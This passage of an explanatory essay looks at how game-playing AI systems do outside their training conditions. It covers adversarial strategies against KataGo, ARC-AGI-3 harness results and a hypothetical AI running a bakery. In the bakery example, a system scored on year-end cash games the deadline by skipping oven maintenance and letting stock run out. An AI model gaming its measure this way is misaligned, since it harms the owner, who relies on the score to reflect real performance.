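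Unlike most players, the attacker could consult a copy of KataGo's network during the game and practise against an opponent that never changed. But people could use its strategy without either advantage. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program on a public Go server, without help from a computer. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, in the same way, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. The original attacker won only a few percent of its games against Leela Zero, however, because the details of its attack were partly tailored to KataGo.

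### Defences against the attack

A person who lost 14 games to the same trick would start looking out for it, but KataGo needed its developers to change its training. They added positions from these attacks to its self-play so that it would learn to protect its rings of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's network mainly combines information from neighbouring points. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

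| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding attack positions to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attackers, but most of the new attackers that won reliably used another version of the ring strategy. The defended networks had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle that an enclosed ring can die. The third result also makes it unlikely that the fault lies only in KataGo's type of network.

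These results date from 2024, and the win rates depend on how much search the defender may use. They show that a system with very strong average play can still lose to an easy, repeatable strategy. AlphaStar's league included exploiters in training to address this problem, but it could only remove the weaknesses they found.

### How people beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2017, before it built OpenAI Five, with a program that played a simplified, one-against-one form of Dota 2. The program had beaten top professionals, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, some players won with tactics it had not met in self-play. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes one such tactic, in which the player got the computer-controlled soldiers on the program's side to chase him around the map while his own soldiers, now unopposed, wore down the program's tower.

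OpenAI Five was harder to exploit. The public's 42 wins against it came from 29 different teams, so 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten it. These teams could have found a repeatable weakness, or they could have been good enough to win more than once without one.

In a live exhibition in January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar by exploiting its response to repeated raids, after losing 5–0 to an earlier version. He loaded a few units into a flying transport and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought most of its army home to defend. MaNa picked his units up and left, then returned as soon as the army had set off again. AlphaStar's army kept marching back and forth while MaNa built a stronger one, and AlphaStar never built the aircraft that could have shot the transport down.

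AlphaStar responded to every raid, and each response made some sense on its own, but it did not recognise the pattern and change its plan, as most experienced players would have done by the third raid. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so the loss is weak evidence about the final AlphaStar. MaNa had also played five games against a closely related program and had a month to think about them, an advantage few later opponents had.

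### Changed rules

A rule change affects both an engine's list of legal moves and its evaluation of positions. If a chess federation abolished castling, a programmer could delete it from the list in minutes, and the search would no longer consider it. But the evaluation would still reflect ordinary chess, in which a king usually reaches safety early, so the engine would play legally but probably misjudge some positions.

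In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues avoided the problem of adapting a trained network to changed rules by training AlphaZero again from random play for each of nine chess variants. One variant had no castling, and another let players capture their own pieces. The method worked for all nine, but none of the networks adapted to a new rule during a game.

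In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested how DQN performs without retraining when a game changes. Many Atari cartridges contain several versions of a game, which players choose with a switch. The researchers trained DQN on the standard version of four games, froze its weights and tested it on the other versions. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One version keeps the same road, chicken and controls, but the cars change speed as they drive. On that version, DQN made only about half as many crossings as an agent trained on it.

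The researchers then tried *regularisation*, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular details of its training data. For example, they randomly switched off parts of the network during training. This helped somewhat, and the resulting network also learned a new version of the game faster than one that started from scratch, even when it could not play that version well without retraining.

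Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on easier versions of games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). A lower score on a harder version wouldn't necessarily show a failure to adapt, since a person might do worse too. In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. In one altered version, the paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. Trained agents did much worse, because they had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a clue to where the ball was going. Agents' performance dropped sharply across several games, learning methods and types of network, while people coped well with the simpler versions.

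Like the CoinRun agent that ran right, these agents had learned a shortcut that training never exposed.

A language-model agent has an advantage when rules change because its designers can describe the new rule to it, but it may not apply the rule correctly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked models whether short chess openings were legal. GPT-4 was much less accurate than with the normal arrangement, which suggests that it relied partly on remembered openings. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result shows a possible failure but is weaker evidence of how current models behave.

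### Games without instructions

An AI system can't rely on remembered openings in an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, made ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, turn-based puzzle games designed to be unfamiliar. The player can see the game and knows which inputs are available, but receives no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, identify a goal, and plan a way to reach it.

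ARC-AGI-3's games differ from nearly all the others in this field because the agent must work out the goal itself. AlphaZero receives a reward for winning, and SIMA 2 receives an instruction. In ARC-AGI-3, only the game's software contains the win condition, so the agent must notice what seems to complete a level and treat that as its goal.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes while playing. In one game, it recorded that it was on turn 5 at position (24, 20), facing west and carrying nothing. In another, it worked out that buttons at certain coordinates changed the length of coloured mechanisms, and gave each button a short name. It could then write a plan as a list of changes, such as extending one mechanism to length 3, shortening another to 2 and then shortening the first to 1. With its weights unchanged, Astra had built during the game something like the rule book that a chess programmer would write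 in advance.

The benchmark also measures how much experience an agent needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because it excludes people who failed, the baseline is somewhat stricter than the performance of a typical person who tries the level. An agent that tries every button hundreds of times may finish a level, but it will score poorly.

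The games stay new only if they are kept secret. The main scores come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to companies' servers when it tests their models. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, companies must agree not to retain the data, though some leakage remains possible over time. The format is also public, so developers can prepare for this general type of game, if not for the particular games in the test.

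### Two harnesses for one model

A language model normally produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In a game with hundreds of moves, the harness has to determine what happens to that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize uses two harnesses that treat it differently:

- The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes for itself and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning.
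- The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

Under the Standard harness, the model retains only its written notes between moves. If it forms a hypothesis that red blocks are dangerous but doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again.

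ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
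| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

How long the model reasons greatly affects its score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even without extended reasoning, far above its best Standard result. Astra could keep its earlier work, which apparently saved it from solving the same problems repeatedly. In the games it completed under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

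ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the differences of a point or two in the Provider Adapter column mean little. Chance variation may also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning under the Standard harness.

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level that took the median person 40 actions, that average would correspond to about 19. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI models could complete the games.

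It is debatable which harness is fairer. The Standard harness allows a direct comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general human abilities should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of ARC Prize's human tests in one respect, because the people in those tests could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, and each company's version may work differently.

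François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, applied a different standard in July 2026. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general features that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By this standard the Provider Adapter is legitimate, because it preserves what the model has worked out and adds no knowledge about the games.

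In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked the predictions against what happened. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its software together.

### From under 1% to a reported 100%

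When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. An April revision of the benchmark's paper gave the best score as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
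|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | ARC Prize's official harness |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's official harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% (reported) | Not stated |

Part of this rise comes from better models and part from the harness. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran the model itself with retained reasoning and compaction, and The Decoder reports that it scored 38.3%. With Astra's two scores, this allows a rough comparison:

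| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 points when the harness did not keep the reasoning and 62 when it did. Keeping the reasoning added about 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Someone who compares Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore credit the new model with a large gain that came from the harness.

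OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the higher figure and claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, also goes too far, in the opposite direction. Sol scored 38.3% with much the same kind of help, so the harness alone cannot explain Astra's 99.9%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize had confirmed the score. The article relies on another news site, Wccftech, and doesn't name the harness used.

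That omission makes the result hard to interpret. A score of 100% would be only 0.1 points better than the previous model's with the Provider Adapter, but 37 points better with the Standard harness, which would also show that the model can choose for itself what to remember. ARC Prize's policy is to label every ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness, but its testing policy still uses the earlier GPT-6 Astra as its example and does not mention the new score. Until ARC Prize's site shows which harness produced the 100%, the firmest results are Astra's two scores from September.

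ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and no random events. The games also pause until the player acts, so the slow thinking that ruined language models' StarCraft games does not hurt performance here.

### AI GameStore

Commercial games are more varied than ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, and people design them to be fun rather than to test intelligence. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring AI systems on all the games that people could invent and enjoy. Nobody can run that test, so they built a small sample of those games.

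The 100 games were drawn from 7,500 on Apple's App Store and Steam, a large store for computer games. The list was first narrowed to popular, highly rated games. A language model then selected those that people could play within a few minutes, that had a measurable score and that didn't depend on specialised knowledge. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each game, and human testers played it and asked for corrections. Making each version took about 30 minutes on average. Testers can also request new variants with altered mechanics, which could not have been in any model's training data.

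In the study, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven language models that can process images played the same games. The harness paused the game after every second of play, gave the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes, and prompted it for the next second's key presses in five steps of 0.2 seconds. The model also received a description of the game, which ARC-AGI-3 does not provide.

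Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game at 100 and combined the results with a *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n scores. The best model reached 8.5, a figure pulled down by the 30 to 40% of games in which the models achieved almost nothing. In most of the other games, they reached roughly 10 to 30% of the human median.

A geometric mean punishes the near-zero results severely. Suppose that a model scores 30 in six games and 1, the lowest score the researchers allowed, in four. The ordinary average is 18.4, but the geometric mean is

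(30⁶ × 1⁴)^(1/10) ≈ 7.7.

The low overall score therefore reflects complete failure in some games and weak play in most of the rest. In a few easy games, models beat the median person. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar mechanism behaves. They also took 12 to 18 times as long as people, but because of the pauses this didn't count against them.

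Even with the pauses, a person can react to a falling object halfway through a second, whereas the model has already committed its key presses for that second. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the interface more than a lack of understanding.

All seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, five months before Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. Current models would probably do much better on AI GameStore too, especially where the difficulty lies in memory or in discovering rules. How much better is unclear, because many of its games involve timing and movement that ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

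### Are language models still bound to fail at new games?

Julian Togelius and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI remains poor at learning new games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that a language model playing an unseen game will meet "almost certain failure". They attribute people's advantage partly to experience outside games. People already understand objects, doors and falling when they start a new game, and game designers rely on this common sense.

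They also say that one reinforcement-learning agent with a reward for curiosity may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while a person usually understands even new mechanics within ten hours. Finally, they argue that a program that was superhuman at a game can fail after small changes to it.

The claim about almost certain failure fairly described the scores in March 2026, but Astra's results show that it no longer holds for short, turn-based puzzle games. Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person who solved these games, even though it had not seen them before and received no instructions. The comparison of learning speeds still applies to agents that learn a game from scratch by trial and error, but no longer to every AI system.

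The point about small changes holds for trained specialists. The altered Pong games support it directly, and KataGo's losses to unusual opponents show a similar weakness under unchanged rules.

Togelius and his colleagues also proposed a much harder test, in which a single system would have to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no previous training on them and in about the time a person needs. They wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving" this. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a system could pass this test, because most popular games are longer, and many run in real time and require the player to interpret a detailed moving picture. SIMA 2 and NitroGen are attempts at parts of the problem, but both learned from large collections of human play.

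The test would also be difficult to run fairly. Popular games have online guides, and a language model has probably been trained on many of them, so it may have a strategy for a game it has never played. The agents that defeated Minecraft's dragon had this advantage. Using newly released games or AI GameStore's altered versions would reduce the problem. Open-ended games are also difficult to use because they may have no agreed way to win. Popular Science gives the example of *Red Dead Redemption*, a game about an outlaw in the American West. Its missions have clear endings, but players may reasonably disagree about what it means to win the whole game. Testers would have to choose a goal before they could measure whether the system had reached it.

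## What games leave out of the real world

Even a game with no agreed way to win gives its player more structure than most jobs do. The software determines what can happen, and a player who loses can start again. Researchers usually run games in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep anything done in it from affecting anything outside. These conditions make an AI system easier to train and test, but ordinary work offers few of them.

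### Seven simplifications

| Simplification | What it does for the system | What it does for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | What worked yesterday still works today | Results from different months are comparable |
| A fast, exact simulator | It can practise millions of times | Thousands of test games cost little |
| Free resets | It can lose as often as it needs to | Every system can start from the same position |
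| A closed list of actions | It never has to invent an option | The evaluator knows everything the system can do |
| A clear ending | A limited set of decisions led to the result | The test has a natural stopping point |
| An automatic score | Feedback arrives without a human judge | Judges cannot disagree about the result |
| No consequences outside | It can safely try reckless moves | Weak or badly behaved systems do no harm |

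Some games lack one or two of these. Minecraft has no fixed ending, for example, and ARC-AGI-3 includes no instructions on how to win. A StarCraft match has all seven, so it makes a useful comparison with an ordinary job.

Suppose an AI system runs a small bakery. It sets prices, orders ingredients, schedules two employees and answers customers' messages. The owner has told it to run the shop well.

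StarCraft's publisher sometimes changes the rules, but it announces the changes and everyone then plays the new version. The bakery's conditions change without notice. A café opens across the road, flour becomes more expensive, and regular customers move away. A pricing policy that worked in March may fail in June, and the system may be unable to identify which change was responsible.

The bakery also has no simulator. Suppose that its profit typically varies by £100 from day to day (the standard deviation) and that a new price would add £5 a day. If the system tries each price for n days, the difference between the two averages has a random error of about

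100 × √(2 ÷ n).

For the £5 gain to be twice this error, n must be 3,200, so testing both prices would take 6,400 days, or more than 17 years. A simulator that ran one day per second would finish in under two hours, but somebody would first have to build one that predicted the customers' behaviour accurately.

AlphaStar chooses from several hundred types of action, and the game accepts nothing else. The bakery system can send any message to anybody, so it could offer a discount, threaten a supplier or promise a wedding cake the shop can't make. Its designers could limit it to a short list of actions, such as changing prices and ordering flour. This would make the system safer and easier to test, but it would also rule out good ideas they hadn't thought of, such as sharing deliveries with the café.

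A StarCraft match usually ends within half an hour, but a bakery has no set end, so anyone evaluating an AI system that runs one has to choose a date. If the score is the money in the bank on 31 December, the system can raise it by skipping the oven's maintenance and letting the stock run out, because the resulting costs come in January, after the test.

### Where the goal stops being measurable

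A bakery's till records a day's takings as exactly as StarCraft records a win. Calculating annual profit requires some judgement, such as how much value the oven has lost. The effect of a single decision, such as changing a price, is harder to establish because it depends on what customers would have bought at the old price. The bakery's reputation and the owner's wish for a quiet life have no agreed unit of measurement.

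Averages can also hide the most important result. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) argues that evaluators of real systems may need to look at the worst-served user instead of the average one. A bakery that serves 999 customers well but gives the thousandth a cake containing nuts, despite an allergy warning, still has a high average even though it put that customer in danger.

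An evaluator could combine these concerns into one number, but would have to decide how many pounds of profit a regular customer or a free weekend is worth. Shannon faced a similar problem when he chose weights for chess pieces. He could have tested his weights by playing games to the end and seeing who won, whereas the bakery has no final result that would show whether the evaluator's weights were right.

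### Where mistakes stop being reversible

The bakery can correct a bad price the next morning. It can refund a customer for a stale loaf, although the customer may not come back. It can't undo an allergic reaction, and an employee who resigns after a month of impossible shifts may refuse to return.

Suppose an unusually large order has a 60% chance of doubling the shop's money and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. The average result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 times the original amount, so a system trained to maximise average money would place the order. In a simulator, bankruptcy ends one attempt, and the next starts with the original amount. A real shop that placed ten such orders in a row would have a chance of about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) of surviving.

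The designers could add a large penalty for bankruptcy, but they would have to think of every such disaster in advance and decide how bad it was. Learning by trial and error makes this harder, because the system learns what to avoid partly by doing it. AlphaStar could lose thousands of matches without harming anyone, but the system's experiments at the bakery would harm suppliers, employees and customers who may not have agreed to take part.

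### Nine challenges of real-world learning

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, who worked at Google and DeepMind, drew up a list of nine challenges that reinforcement learning faces outside simulations. StarCraft contains some of them:

| Challenge | In StarCraft II | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few attempts on the real system | No; many copies of the game can run at once | One shop, one day at a time |
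| Delays in observing, acting or receiving rewards | Yes | Flour arrives days after the order |
| Very many possible states and actions | Yes | Any price for every product |
| Limits that the system must rarely or never break | No; the game blocks illegal actions | Food-safety and employment law |
| Hidden information and changing conditions | Yes | Customers' opinions, wear on the oven |
| Several goals, or unclear ones | No; a player needs only to win | Profit, reputation, the owner's free time |
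| Decisions within a strict time limit | Yes | A customer waiting at the counter |
| Learning from old records alone | No; recordings help, but practice is available | Sales records, only for prices the owner tried |
| Explaining decisions to the people in charge | No | The owner asks why bread costs twice as much |

StarCraft has four of the nine challenges, and they are a large part of why it is so much harder than chess. Success at StarCraft is therefore reasonable evidence that a method can cope with hidden information and time pressure, but it provides little evidence about how the method would handle the other five challenges.

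Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain why engineers can't always get around these problems by building a simulator. Some systems, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model properly. Others vary too much, as when a robot arm has to assemble whatever objects arrive. The AI then has to learn using data from the real system, where a single step may take anywhere from an hour to several months.

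Old records are of limited help because they contain few safety violations, which the people who ran the system tried to avoid. A careful baker's records may include no allergic reactions, so an AI that learned only from those records would have no example of the mistake it most needs to avoid. Managers may also take a safety rule for granted and never write it down.

### Simulated robots with delays and faulty sensors

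Researchers can add some of these difficulties to a simulation one at a time. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, did this for four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, and making a two-legged figure, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The researchers trained two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 attempts per task and repeated each experiment five times.

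The researchers first delayed the system's actions or observations by up to 20 time steps. The longer the delay, the worse both algorithms performed. Delaying rewards reduced performance less, and in most tasks scores didn't fall much until the delay reached about 100 steps. The researchers suggest that the algorithms could still connect a late reward with the action that had earned it. In the humanoid task, where that connection was less obvious, performance fell quickly.

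Faulty sensors also caused large losses in performance. Some stuck at their last value for a while, and others dropped out and sent a default value. But the algorithms mostly learned to ignore extra inputs that contained only random numbers. Changes to the body or its surroundings were more serious. A policy trained under normal conditions often failed completely when the researchers changed something like the length of the pole or the friction of the ground.

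To study constraints, they set limits on such things as the cart's position and acceleration. An algorithm rewarded only for the task ignored these limits. The researchers then used a combined reward,

(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits respected,

where α sets the importance of the limits. Raising α soon reduced the violations, but raising it too far made the agents much worse at the task. This is the bakery owner's problem in miniature. Somebody has to choose α, and the reward formula can't say which choice is right.

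Finally, the researchers combined most of the difficulties, leaving out the constraints and the competing goals. In the mild version, actions and observations each arrived three steps late, so an action took effect six steps after the situation that prompted it. Rewards came ten steps late. At each step a sensor had a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out. The researchers also added slight noise, ten meaningless inputs and small changes to the body or pole. D4PG received these average scores:

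| Task | No added difficulties | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walking | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walking | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

DMPO did worse on the humanoid, falling from 788 to 1.3 in the mild version.

The size of these drops is surprising because each mild difficulty alone had left the algorithms close to their best scores. If nine difficulties each independently lowered the score by 5%, 0.95⁹, or 63%, of it would remain. The cart kept 56% and the humanoid only 11%. The humanoid is the least stable of the four, so a late or wrong correction can make it fall. A test that adds one real-world difficulty to a game can therefore overestimate how well a system will handle several at once.

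Learning from stored data alone was also difficult. A version of D4PG restricted to such data failed in all four tasks. Another algorithm, designed for stored data, learned to walk reasonably well with two and four legs but failed with the humanoid and the cart. Larger datasets made little difference.

Both main algorithms date from 2018, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their results as a baseline from learners not designed for these conditions. Newer methods would probably score higher, so the experiments are better evidence of which difficulties matter and how they combine than of what AI systems can do today.

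### Why evaluators still choose games

These experiments were possible only because the robots were simulated. The researchers could run the same task with and without a three-step delay and attribute the difference to the delay. A real business, such as a bakery, can't rerun the same day with only one condition changed.

Repeatability also makes small improvements measurable. Stockfish's developers could measure a change of about two Elo points by running 100,000 games. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) says that benchmarks have driven much of AI's progress because researchers can reproduce the results, give every system the same test and repeat it cheaply.

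Games also make it easier to compare an AI with people. AlphaStar's evaluators could place it among about 90,000 ranked players. For puzzle games that nobody has played, researchers can pay people to play them at an affordable price. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost roughly $13 before bonuses. A human baseline for the bakery would need a year of a manager's time and a second shop with similar customers.

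Finally, some games have known answers. A program that has solved a chess endgame can determine whether a move was correct, not just whether it worked. Nobody can calculate the highest profit the bakery could have made last year, so an evaluator would have to compare many shops to tell a good manager from a lucky one. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues find evaluation more standardised for games with clear limits than for most other uses of AI in games.

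The same advantages can lead researchers to measure what is convenient. Chollet warns that optimising for one number encourages shortcuts in everything that number doesn't measure. His example is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

A high score shows that a system has a skill, and for some purposes that is enough. Someone who wants to analyse chess games needs a strong engine, however it became strong. Chollet accepts a task score as the right measure when people want the system to do only that task, exactly as specified.

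A program's score in a game is not reliable evidence of general intelligence. If a person plays chess well, we can assume that they learn well, because nobody is born knowing chess. But a program may have got its skill from an opening book, a hand-written evaluation or millions of practice games. Chollet says that developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can "buy" any level of skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

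MuZero's Atari results look less impressive when judged by how much practice it needed, because it played each game for about 46,000 times as long as the human tester. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tester already knew about everyday objects such as ladders. That is why Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes prior knowledge into account.

He distinguishes several degrees of *generalisation*, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that has listed every tic-tac-toe position does not generalise at all, because it never meets a new position. An agent that completes new levels of CoinRun shows *local* generalisation, since the levels come from the same generator as its training levels. *Broad* generalisation means handling situations the developers did not foresee across a whole field of activity. One of his examples is a robot that can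 make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The bakery would need broad generalisation, while most game scores show only the local kind.

Chollet also asks whether a task is new to the developers as well as to the system. Stockfish often meets positions it has never searched, but its developers knew it would play chess. A collection of many games doesn't solve this problem if the developers know which games are in it, because they can prepare for each one.

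ARC-AGI-3 is meant to meet his standard by using secret games and counting the actions a player needs. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts are therefore better evidence of efficient learning than a high score in Go would be. But the count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out what the model learned from its training data, which may include many similar puzzles, and what the human players had learned in their lives.

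ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It says ARC-AGI-3 is too narrow to show that a system has this ability, because the benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world."

Some critics object to the definition as well as the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzles may measure talent for those puzzles. This seems a fair criticism of any single benchmark. Researchers could test it by checking whether the systems that learn ARC-AGI-3's games fastest also learn other unfamiliar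 tasks fastest.

### The case for learning from the real world

The real world isn't harder than video games in every way, despite the comparison with the bakery. NYU Tandon quotes Togelius as saying that it is "both harder and easier than video games."

A game character can open a door with one button, while a robot has to find the handle, grip it and pull. But gravity works the same way in every kitchen, while each new game can change what the buttons do and how far a character can jump. An AI system running a bakery also faces no opponent like AlphaStar's exploiters, which trained only to find weaknesses. It can succeed without making a competing café fail, and it doesn't need to find the best possible price. If it is unsure what a customer wants, it can ask, while a StarCraft player can't learn where the enemy's army is by asking.

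In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, one of AlphaZero's main developers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that agents can handle a broad range of problems and still make their own discoveries if they learn from long streams of their own experience in the world. They acknowledge that agents trained in simulations did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models later gained breadth by learning from human text but, in Silver and Sutton's view, lost the ability to make discoveries like AlphaZero's new chess strategies.

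The real world has no built-in score like a game's, but "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that it offers many other signals, including profit, sales, exam results and heart rates. The paper calls a reward *grounded* if it comes from the consequences of an action. A customer who eats a cake and says it was good provides a grounded signal, while an expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that people will like it does not. Grounded signals let an agent discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

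No single signal captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a flexible reward. A neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, then adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. For the bakery, the reward might start as weekly profit in pounds plus 2 points for each regular customer:

| Policy | Profit | Regular customers | Reward at 2 points each | Reward at 6 points each |
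|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | £1,000 | 200 | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| Higher prices | £1,150 | 170 | 1,490 | 2,170 |

Under the first reward, higher prices score better. If the owner complains about losing regular customers, the network can raise their weight to 6. The old prices then score better again, so nobody has to know the right weight at the start.

This plausibly addresses unclear goals, but it works less well for irreversible mistakes. The owner can complain only after noticing the damage, and by then some of the 30 lost customers may have settled on the café. Silver and Sutton say people could often correct a bad reward step by step through trial and error, but they admit this isn't guaranteed. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

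They see some advantages for safety as well. An agent that keeps learning could adapt when equipment broke or when its behaviour upset people, whereas a fixed program might carry on as before. Real experiments also take time, which could slow the improvement of AI systems. A new drug still needs trials, for example, however quickly a computer designs it. The bakery's 17-year price test is an extreme case of the same limit, and suggests an agent would need to start with a lot of knowledge instead of learning everything from one shop.

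Silver and Sutton's strongest example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. This shows how far experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But a proof checker follows fixed rules, judges each attempt automatically and lets the system start over at any time, so AlphaProof's environment was closer to chess than to the real world. The health assistant and personal tutor that Silver and Sutton describe, which would have to learn from people's lives over months or years, were still proposals.

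## What happened when methods and agents left the game

Silver and Sutton's health assistant was still a proposal, but engineers had already used game-playing methods to compress YouTube videos, control plasma in a fusion machine and steer balloons. These tasks kept most of the simplifications that make games easy to learn. Later, language-model agents ran a small shop, a less clearly defined task, and did much worse with real customers than in simulation.

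### MuZero compresses videos

A codec, the program that compresses a video, sets how much detail to discard from each frame. In VP9, a codec YouTube uses widely, this setting is a whole number from 0 to 255, and lower numbers keep more detail but use more data. The video's total data is limited, so data used on a person sitting still at the beginning is unavailable for a football match at the end.

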